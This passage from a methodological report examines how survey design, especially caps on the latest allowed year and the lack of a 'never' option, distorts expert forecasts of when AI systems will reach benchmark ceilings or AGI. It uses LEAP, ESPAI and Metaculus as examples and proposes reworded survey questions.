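The right forecast depends on how the organizers plan to settle the question. If they will record any result above METR's 16-hour limit as 16 hours, a forecaster who expects 40 hours should enter 16. If they will wait until METR has built longer tasks and measured the system again, the same forecaster should enter 40.

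## Forecasts of the year a benchmark ceiling is reached

A survey can ask when AI systems will reach a given score, instead of what score they will have on a given date. This avoids the 100% limit on answers, but the survey form may still have a latest year that forecasters can enter.

### How scores and dates are linked

Let S(t) be the best score that any system has achieved by date t, and let T(c) be the date on which a system first scores at least c. On a fixed test, the best score so far can't fall. So if a system has reached c by date t, the best score at t is at least c, and the reverse is also true. These are two descriptions of one event, and a consistent forecaster gives them the same probability:

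P(T(c) ≤ t) = P(S(t) ≥ c)

Suppose Ana's 75% quantile for the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2031 is 90%. She then thinks there is a 25% chance that a system reaches 90% by that date, so her 25% quantile for the date of reaching 90% is about the start of 2031. An upper quantile for the score corresponds to a lower quantile for the date because high scores and early dates both mean fast progress. If Ana instead gives 2036 as her 25% quantile for the date, at least one of her two answers doesn't express what she believes.

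By the same reasoning, LEAP's score forecasts also imply dates. At least a quarter of the experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a median score of 90% or more for the end of 2030, so their median year for reaching 90% should be 2030 or earlier. Half of the experts put their 75th percentile at 93% or higher, so each expert in that half should see at least a 25% chance that a system reaches 93% by the end of 2030.

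The identity holds only if both questions use the same test and the same eligible results. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect a score of 90% on the corrected version of FrontierMath in 2027 and never expect that score on the original. The score must also be the highest achieved so far. The latest score can fall, so the chance that some system has reached c by date t may be higher than the chance that the latest score is at c on that date.

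### What each maximum hides

In this invented example, five forecasters answer two questions about the same benchmark. The date form does not accept years after 2040 and has no option for "never".

| What the forecaster expects | Best score at the end of 2030 | Year of the first perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score in 2027 | 100% | 2027 |
| A perfect score in 2029 | 100% | 2029 |
| A perfect score in 2036 | 80% | 2036 |
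| A perfect score in 2055 | 50% | 2040 |
| 93% in 2028 and no progress after that | 93% | 2040 |

Forecasters who expect the ceiling in 2027 and those who expect it in 2029 both give the maximum score of 100%, so their scores don't show who expects it earlier. If the survey asks for a year instead, everyone who expects the ceiling after 2040, the last year allowed, gives the same answer. A survey that asks both questions loses much less information, because forecasters who all answer 100% can still give different years, and those who all answer 2040 can still give different scores.

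### "Never" and "after the last year"

The forecaster who expects scores to stop at 93% expects a higher score in 2030 than the one who expects a perfect score in 2036. She may think that 7% of the problems have wrong answer keys, or that developers will stop running the test once it no longer helps them. But when asked for the year of a perfect score, she gives the same answer as someone who expects it in 2055.

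If the organizers extended the form to 2100, the slow forecaster would change her answer from 2040 to 2055. The forecaster who expects no perfect score would change from 2040 to 2100, and then to 2200 if the organizers extended the form to that year.

Most forecasters aren't certain whether any system will ever get a perfect score. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that none will. Her probability of a perfect score by any given year can then never exceed 70%, so she has no 75% quantile to enter. She still has a median, which is the year by which she would be 71% sure of a perfect score if she knew that one would come eventually, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

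When some forecasters in a group answer "never", an analyst can rank that answer after every year. The median is still a year if fewer than half of the group answer "never", but there is no meaningful mean.

### From a conditional year to an overall one

LEAP's median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, then forecast the year of arrival assuming that it does. This second forecast is truncated in the strict statistical sense because it excludes later arrivals and "never", but we know the excluded probability is 20%.

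Let F be the probability that AGI arrives by a certain year, assuming it arrives before 2100. (As in the survey, "arrives" means that most panelists agree it exists.) The overall probability for that year is 0.80 × F. To find the year with even odds, we solve

0.80 × F = 0.50, so F = 0.625.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, F is 0.50 in 2050 and 0.75 in 2065. The value we need, 0.625, is halfway between them, so linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. The same method works for the other quantiles.

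| Probability | Year, assuming arrival before 2100 | Year overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2057–2058 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |

The correction grows from about three years at the lower quantile to about 26 years at the upper one. The 2091 date is much less certain than the other two. It requires F = 0.9375, and beyond 2065 we know only that F reaches 1 by 2100, so a differently shaped curve could put this date almost anywhere between 2065 and 2100. There is no 90% year before 2100.

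A median arrival year of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, is consistent with very different overall forecasts. With the same conditional quartiles, a 95% chance of arrival before 2100 would put the overall median at about 2052, and a 60% chance would put it at about 2077. If the chance were below 50%, AGI would probably not arrive before 2100, but the conditional median would still be 2050.

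These calculations are only an illustration, because they treat the group's medians as if one person had given them all. The expert with the median probability may not be the expert with the median year. Suppose there are three experts, and each one's 75% quantile is 15 years after her conditional median.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year, assuming arrival before 2100 | Even-odds year overall |
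|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 2040 | about 2100 |
| Bea | 80% | 2060 | 2067–2068 |
| Carla | 95% | 2050 | about 2052 |

The group's medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP, so the shortcut gives 2057 or 2058. But the median of the three experts' own even-odds years is 2067 or 2068. Someone who has the individual answers should calculate each expert's even-odds year before taking the median.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

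In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked AI researchers to forecast dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the results of the 2023 round, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed its data.

Half of the respondents got questions with fixed years, such as how likely a milestone is to be feasible within 20 years. The other half got questions with fixed probabilities, such as how many years it will take until the milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible. Someone who answers "50%" to the first question should answer "20 years" to the second.

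One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These were the median answers:

| Fixed years: probability | Fixed probabilities: years |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years: 10% | 10% chance: 5 years |
| Within 20 years: 30% | 50% chance: 20 years |
| Within 40 years: 50% | 90% chance: 50 years |

People asked to name the year with even odds put it 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Adamczewski notes that asking about fixed years systematically leads to later predictions. For automating the work of a retail salesperson, the median probability by 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the people asked for an even-odds year chose 2043 or earlier.

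It isn't clear which half's answers are closer to what researchers believe. The years in the question may influence answers, as a stated range can. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 10% may also suggest that it will get that high.

The two formats also have different limits. A probability can't go above 100% or below 0%. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that machines could do the retail job by 2073, and at least 15% gave a 0% chance of "full automation of labor", in which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, within 50 years. A researcher who thinks full automation is impossible can answer 0%, but one who is sure it will take 80 years would give the same answer.

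The fixed-probability questions used text fields that accepted enormous numbers. For a 90% chance of full automation, the median answer was 100 years and the mean was about a million years. A few people must have typed huge numbers, probably because the form gave them no better way to write "never". Without a maximum year, late answers aren't truncated, but a few of them make the mean useless.

### How fitted curves fill in the late years

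To combine the two halves, an analyst needs each respondent's probability for every year, but they gave only three points each. Earlier analyses fitted a Gamma curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the probabilities for each year.

A respondent who gave the median fixed-year answers on full automation would have said 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. All three curves in this table match those answers to within about half a percentage point.

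| Curve | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 158 years | 281 years |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 229 years | 621 years |
| Levels off at 10% | 0% | 2% | 10% | never | never |

The expert gave no forecast beyond 50 years. The Gamma curve fitted to her answers implies a median in the 2180s because every Gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

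The Gamma curve also sometimes changes the probabilities a respondent gave. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski shows one respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. This cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. It happened partly because the software counted an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same error near 50%.

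Adamczewski replaced the Gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. To his surprise, the group's combined curve hardly changed. He points out that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. His result suggests that the choice among curves that eventually reach 100% matters little, but it doesn't show what would happen if some of the probability went to "never".

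How the curves are combined matters more. This table gives the years in which the combined probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of Gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of Gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because of the slowest respondents. If a quarter of the curves are still near zero, the mean can't be much above 75%, even if everyone else is certain. The date on which it reaches 80% therefore depends on when the slowest curves rise, which is often centuries after the last year in the fixed-year questions. The median passes 80% once more than half of the curves have, however late the rest rise.

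Part of the difference between 2843 and 2103 comes from pooling the two milestones, which Adamczewski regards as two wordings of nearly the same question. He is very unsure that the median is the better method. He recommends publishing at least two points on the curve and the spread of opinion around it. In his pooled results, the middle half of experts put the chance of automation by 2103 between 25% and 100%.

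### LEAP's dates for two AI benchmarks

The LEAP panel has also forecast when AI systems will pass two thresholds that lie below any ceiling. One is to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The other is to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. These are the median years:

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
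|---|---|---|---|
| Beating superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

The ForecastBench dates come from a survey wave published in February 2026, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses. The dates for eight-hour tasks come from the same wave as the AGI question. Neither Good Judgment's article nor the institute's summary gives the range of years panelists could enter. Censoring is unlikely to have changed the medians because the dates are so close, but a range effect is harder to rule out, especially for the public's date of 2037.

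We can compare the dates for eight-hour tasks with the same panel's time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 (3 to 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 in April). By the identity, a forecaster's median horizon should reach eight hours on her median date for eight-hour tasks. For the table, we assume that each group's median date falls in the middle of its median year.

| | Doubling time implied for April to December 2026 | Doubling time implied from then to eight hours |
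|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7 months | 15 months |
| Experts | 7 months | 34 months |
| Public | 8 months | 89 months |

Together, the answers imply that progress slows abruptly at the start of 2027, which some panelists may expect. But the date question also seems stricter, because tasks of "eight hours or more" include some that take much longer than eight hours. An answer form that extended far into the future could also have led panelists to give later dates, especially those with no firm view. The answers are also group medians, so the combination may not be held by any one panelist.

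### When a system has beaten the superforecasters

ForecastBench uses an adjusted Brier score, on which lower is better and zero is perfect. The threshold is the superforecasters' score, so AI systems can pass it and still have room to improve. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. A linear extrapolation of the trend projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The median forecasts of experts and the public, collected later, fall years after that interval ends.

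In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The panel had forecast when AI would *beat* the benchmark, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. If parity counted, even the superforecasters' median forecast of 2028 would have been too late.

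Such a crossing is hard to date. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Scores can also shift as more questions resolve, so a system past the threshold might fall behind it again. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, which could move the threshold.

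Luck can also bring the date forward. One LEAP respondent pointed out that with enough evaluations, some system will eventually beat the mark by chance. Suppose no system is as good as the superforecasters, but each two-week round has a 2% chance that some system looks better than they do. If the rounds are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 41%. A forecaster can therefore give an early date without believing that AI will be the better forecaster by then. Good Judgment reports that many respondents who gave early dates thought passing the threshold wouldn't mean much.

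Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. It says language models haven't equaled them in Good Judgment's client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

### Dates from a statistical model

A statistical model also needs an assumption about the ceiling, even though it has no answer form. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on three benchmarks in two steps. They first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings, which are based on users choosing the better of two chatbot answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores.

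For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the model predicts no date for a perfect score. Pimpale and colleagues instead gave dates for reaching 90%, which they describe as an arbitrary marker of strong performance. For RE-Bench, they used a score of 1, the level of human experts.

| Benchmark and threshold | Central date | 95% interval | Model's forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
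|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume that developers put a lot of effort into tools and prompts. With a simple setup, the central dates were January 2028 for SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 for Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast used only results from testers who had not put much effort into tools and prompts, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that it might be too cautious.

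The last column shows results collected by Epoch AI. RE-Bench passed its threshold about a year before the central date. That is inside the 95% interval, but the interval is nearly eight years wide, which makes it a weak test. The other two benchmarks were below 90% at the end of 2025, so their scores are a better test than their dates. The model was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and much too pessimistic about Cybench.

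On Cybench, the model's curve rises from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, with the log-odds of the score increasing linearly. It passes 82% in about July, so actual progress was roughly half a year ahead of the model.

The same line reaches 90% in December 2026, 99% in about May 2028, and 99.9% in the fall of 2029, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Someone who reads the 90% date as the date when AI "solves" Cybench could be off by years. If broken tasks hold the effective ceiling at 88%, scores will never reach 90%, whatever the trend in ratings.

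The model underestimated progress on RE-Bench, but some respondents to the AI 2025 survey overestimated it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on that question.

In all of the model's forecasts, the range of possible dates extended further toward late years than toward early ones, and a form with a last year cuts off the late end. A form ending in 2030 would have lowered the upper end of the RE-Bench interval from 2033 to 2030.

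## Question formats that avoid or measure the pile-up

A form that ends in 2030 can still capture forecasts for later years. The simplest way is to keep the range and ask how likely the outcome is to fall after 2030.

### The probability beyond the range

Ranges on Metaculus can have open or closed bounds. Closed bounds force forecasters to put all their probability inside the range. In Metaculus's example of a candidate's vote share, a range from 0% to 100% should have closed bounds because no other result is possible, while a range from 30% to 70% should have open bounds, even if a result outside it is unlikely.

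On Metaculus, the forecaster sees her bell curve and a table of her quartiles, with an extra row such as "> 500" for outcomes past the end of the range. She can increase the number in that row by moving the slider all the way to one side. She can also add up to four more bell curves and weight them, which lets her put most of her probability mid-range and the rest far beyond the end. On the Swift Centre's forecasting platform, forecasters can type the percentage beyond the end directly.

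Metaculus grades forecasts with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. For outcomes inside the range, it uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. If the outcome is above an open upper bound, Metaculus treats the forecast as an answer to the question "Will the value be above the upper bound?"

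Suppose the question on the revenue of AI workers had an open upper bound at $3 trillion, and revenue turned out to be $5 trillion. A forecaster who had put 30% probability above $3 trillion would score ln 0.30, about −1.2, while one who had put 5% there would score about −3.0. Under Carlini's cap, both could have entered the same range and missed. But each forecaster would get the same score if revenue were $50 trillion, so the format doesn't reward predicting how far revenue would exceed the maximum.

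Closed bounds have a less obvious problem when the maximum itself is a likely outcome. In *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, a user called jkraybill asked how the curve behaves at a bound, and Sylvain Chevalier replied for Metaculus that the site doesn't support a lump of probability at a single point. According to the site's documentation for programmers, an ordinary forecast has 200 steps, each of which can hold at most 20% of the probability.

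On a benchmark question with a range from 0% to 100%, each step is half a point wide. A forecaster who gives a perfect score a 60% chance has to spread that 60% over at least three steps, from 98.5% to 100%. Her recorded median is at most about 98.75%, although her true median is 100%. The question writer can fix this by ending the range just below the maximum and leaving the upper end open. On a test with 400 problems, a single mistake gives 99.75%, so if the range ends at 99.8%, the probability above it is the probability of a perfect score.

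In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) asked people to predict sports results or other participants' preferences. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who also gave a full probability distribution usually became more overconfident, apparently because filling it in reinforced what they already believed. This is a reason for caution about Metaculus' curves, but it is less relevant to a survey that adds one box for the probability beyond the maximum.

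### Asking whether, then when

A two-step question, like the one the Forecasting Research Institute used for AGI, first asks how likely an event is to happen by the last year of the range, such as 2040, and then asks when it will happen if it does.

An open-ended date range records the same information in one answer. When Metaculus introduced open ranges, its example was a question about supersonic transport, where any date after 2030 would earn the same points and could be read as "never".

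The two formats can even give forecasters the same score. Let p be the forecaster's probability that the event happens by the end of 2040, and let f(t) be the height of her curve at date t, assuming that it does. The height of her overall curve at t is p × f(t), and

ln(p × f(t)) = ln p + ln f(t).

The organizers can therefore give each answer its own log score and add the two. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2040, only the first answer counts, and she scores ln(1 − p).

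As a result, skeptics' dates rarely get graded. Metaculus similarly annuls its conditional questions and doesn't score them if the condition fails. A forecaster who gives the event a 10% chance expects her date to be scored only one time in ten, so she has little reason to think hard about it. Yet a survey that publishes the median of the conditional years gives her year as much weight as anyone else's.

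A third question could separate "after 2040" from "never", but as long as the event remains possible, nobody can grade a forecast of "never".

### Limits set by the experts

Researchers who interview experts can avoid stating a maximum by asking each expert to name her own. In *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, Alhussain and Oakley (2017) first ask for lower and upper plausible bounds, outside which a value would be very unlikely, and then ask for quantiles. The interviewer fits a curve to the answers and shows it to the expert, who can then revise her answers. Interviewers also ask for the limits first when they follow the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a widely used set of documents, templates and software for such interviews.

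Alhussain and Oakley think that giving two bounds may weaken anchoring, because an expert can't use both numbers as her starting point. The interviewer can also ask why an expert chose a particular bound. One who names 93% as the highest plausible benchmark score, for example, may expect broken problems to keep scores from going higher.

In Roger Cooke's method, the analyst works out a shared range after the experts have answered. Experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The analyst takes the lowest 5% quantile and the highest 95% quantile, then widens that range, usually by 10% of its width at each end. If the lowest is $0.1 trillion and the highest is $20 trillion, the range extends to about $22 trillion at the top.

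The analyst then spreads each expert's top 5% of probability between that expert's 95% quantile and the end of the range, so one optimist can affect everybody's forecasts. If an expert's 95% quantile is $3 trillion, the range ends at $22 trillion, and the probability is spread evenly, her top 5% contributes about $0.62 trillion to her mean. If the optimist left and the next-highest 95% quantile were $5 trillion, the range would end at about $5.5 trillion and the same 5% would contribute only $0.21 trillion.

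The evidence that naming limits first improves calibration is weak. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which 21, 24 and 34 experts predicted disease rates or the numbers of marine invertebrates. The experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then said how confident they were that the true value lay within the limits. Their 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research.

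Two of the studies suggest that this procedure works better than one that fixes the confidence level in advance. The estimated improvement was moderate (0.61 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.04 to 1.18), but the true improvement could be close to zero. Because experts gave their limits in both procedures, the comparison supports letting people choose their own confidence level but doesn't show that the limits should come first.

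Changing only whether the best guess comes before or after the limits seems to make little difference. When members of the public estimated percentages online, their intervals, rescaled to 80% confidence, contained the true value about 62% to 67% of the time, with no significant difference between the two orders. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last.

Widening the range and asking again looks more promising. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023), in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision in the elicitation*, compared three ways to widen people's ranges in two experiments with general knowledge questions. Offering hypothetical bets and asking for counterarguments didn't help much. Automatically stretching people's first ranges, then asking for new forecasts over the wider ones, worked better, especially when people gave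 probabilities for fixed values. Cooke's method also widens the range but doesn't ask the experts again, so this result doesn't directly support it.

Experts can also give a range without naming any limits. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of choices in a computer program, which builds a range from the values they haven't ruled out. In four experiments, one of them a forecasting task, people were much less overconfident with this method than with eight methods that asked for numbers directly.

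Interviews take up a lot of time for both interviewer and expert. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials, over half of which used some version of SHELF. Most arranged interviews in person. Interviewing LEAP's 339 experts for 44 minutes each, the time its median expert spent on a survey, would take about 250 hours every month. Asking for limits on a web form takes much less work, but nobody is there to explain what "plausible" means.

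### Several thresholds

Researchers can ask when AI systems will first reach 80%, 90% and 95%, instead of asking for the best score at the end of 2030. A forecaster who expects scores to stop at 93% can then give dates for 80% and 90%, and say that scores will probably never reach 95%. Researchers also learn sooner who was right, because they can grade the date for 80% without waiting for the others.

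The answers only form a consistent series if the same people answer every question. Metaculus lets forecasters skip parts of a question group and scores each part independently. Suppose three forecasters expect a score of 80% in 2028, 2031 and 2034 respectively, and only the first also forecasts when the score will reach 95%, answering 2030. The published medians would be 2031 for 80% and 2030 for 95%, which is impossible, although no forecaster contradicted herself. An analyst can avoid this by using only forecasters who answered every part, but this discards everyone else's answers.

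Three thresholds also don't provide three independent tests of a forecaster. If progress is faster than she expected, her dates for all three will probably be too late. Metaculus says it typically changes the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, especially those in groups.

The list of thresholds may influence answers, as lists of intervals do. The highest threshold should be below the effective ceiling, unless the organizers want to know whether people think the ceiling is real.

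### Error rates and scales without a top

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 99% is only nine points on a percentage scale, but it cuts the error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%. A survey can instead ask what share of the problems the best system will get wrong, using a logarithmic scale where 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally far apart. This gives forecasters more room to express differences between accuracies near 100%.

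When a question asks for the error rate, people who expect a perfect score will still pile up, but at 0% instead of 100%. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the form needs a separate box for it. The corrected FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 have 285 private problems, so the lowest possible error rate above zero is about 0.35%.

Broken problems also hide improvement on this scale. Suppose 5% of the problems are broken and always count as errors. If a system improves from failing 5% of the sound problems to failing 0.5%, it makes a tenth as many mistakes on them, but its measured error rate falls only from 9.8% to 5.5%.

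The choice of scale can also affect the group's forecast. If two experts expect error rates of 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while averaging the logarithms gives 1%. Researchers who use this format should say which average they publish.

Elo ratings, like METR's time horizons, have no fixed maximum, but there are limits to what they can measure. Under the standard formula, a system rated 800 points above its opponent should win 99% of their comparisons, and one rated 1,200 points above should win 99.9%. In 200 comparisons, the first would lose about two and the second probably none. That difference is too small to distinguish the two systems reliably, so a forecast of a 1,200-point lead rather than an 800-point lead would be hard to grade without stronger opponents or many more comparisons.

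### Different maximums for different people

Organizers can estimate how much the maximum changed the answers by randomly assigning respondents different maximums, though this doesn't prevent a pile-up. Each respondent sees an ordinary form, and the organizers record its maximum.

Apart from the large sample it requires, the main drawback of this format is that the two groups' answers can't simply be averaged. If one form ends in 2050 and the other in 2100, an answer of 2050 may mean "2050 or later" on the shorter form, but it means 2050 on the longer one. The organizers can combine the groups with a censored model, but if the shorter range also changed people's answers, they should publish the results separately.

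### One question rewritten

Suppose a survey asks about the Harbor test, an invented benchmark with 400 science problems:

> In what year will an AI system first score 100% on the Harbor test? Enter a year from 2027 to 2040.

Ana gives this a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2040. She enters 2040, and nobody can tell what she meant.

The organizers should first add that only the current version of the test counts, including any wrong answer keys. They can then keep the range and ask for the probability beyond it:

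> How likely is it that an AI system will first score 100% on the Harbor test in each of these periods: 2027–2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2040, and after 2040 or never? Your answers should add up to 100%.

Ana answers 5%, 15%, 10% and 70%. The organizers now know that she expects no perfect score by the end of 2040, though the list of periods may have influenced how she divided the rest. A two-step version needs no list:

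> a. How likely is it that an AI system will score 100% on the Harbor test by the end of 2040?
>
> b. If this happens, by the end of which year is there a 50% chance that it will have happened?

Ana answers 30% and 2033. To add thresholds, the organizers put both parts in terms of a score:

> For each of the scores 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%:
>
> a. How likely is it that an AI system will reach at least this score on the Harbor test by the end of 2040?
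>
> b. Assuming one does, by the end of which year is there a 50% chance that it will have happened?

The last column of this table multiplies Ana's first answer by one half.

| Score | Chance by the end of 2040 | Median year, assuming it happens by then | Overall chance by that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 2029 | 47.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 2031 | 42.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 2034 | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 2033 | 15% |

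Ana's forecasts are consistent even though her year for 100% is earlier than her year for 95%. She thinks a perfect score will happen only if progress is fast, in which case it will happen early. A score of 95% could also come from slower progress, which makes its median year later. An automatic check on the order of the years would wrongly reject her answers. The check should compare overall probabilities, because the chance of reaching 95% by any given year must be at least as high as the chance of reaching 100%.

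This version asks for eight numbers instead of one. If the organizers can ask for only two, the two-step question about 90% is probably best, because it doesn't depend on every answer key being right.

### What a survey report should publish

However the question is worded, readers need a few facts to interpret the answers. A report on an invented survey of 204 experts could give them in a short note:

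> The form showed and accepted years from 2027 to 2100. Four experts left the question blank. Of the 200 who answered, 1% entered 2027 and 15% entered 2100 (18% after weighting). The answers at 2100 include one of 2150 that we changed to 2100. The median is 2050 with all answers and 2046 without those at 2027 and 2100.

Readers can tell from the permitted range where to expect a pile-up, and the note should indicate whether respondents could see that range. If the survey asks for several quantiles, the report should give the share of answers at each bound for every quantile. These figures have to be specific to each question, unlike the overall share of adjusted forecasts that Murphy and colleagues give.

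Researchers who clip answers should report the limits and how many answers they changed. Otherwise readers can't distinguish an expert who chose 2100 from one who entered 2150 and had the answer clipped to 2100.

The median without the answers at the bounds is useful only as a check, because leaving out the experts who entered 2100 removes mostly people who expect a late date or none. The resulting 2046 is therefore not a better estimate than 2050, but the four-year gap shows how much the median depends on those experts. If the report also gives a mean, it should be recalculated with each 2100 replaced by a later year, such as 2150 and then 2500, to show how little the answers constrain it.

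Reports should also describe how the organizers prepared the experts. Only 22 of the 41 publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed reported any training. Instructions matter particularly in a survey with a maximum, because an expert who was told to enter 2100 for "never" means something different by that answer than one who had to guess what to enter.
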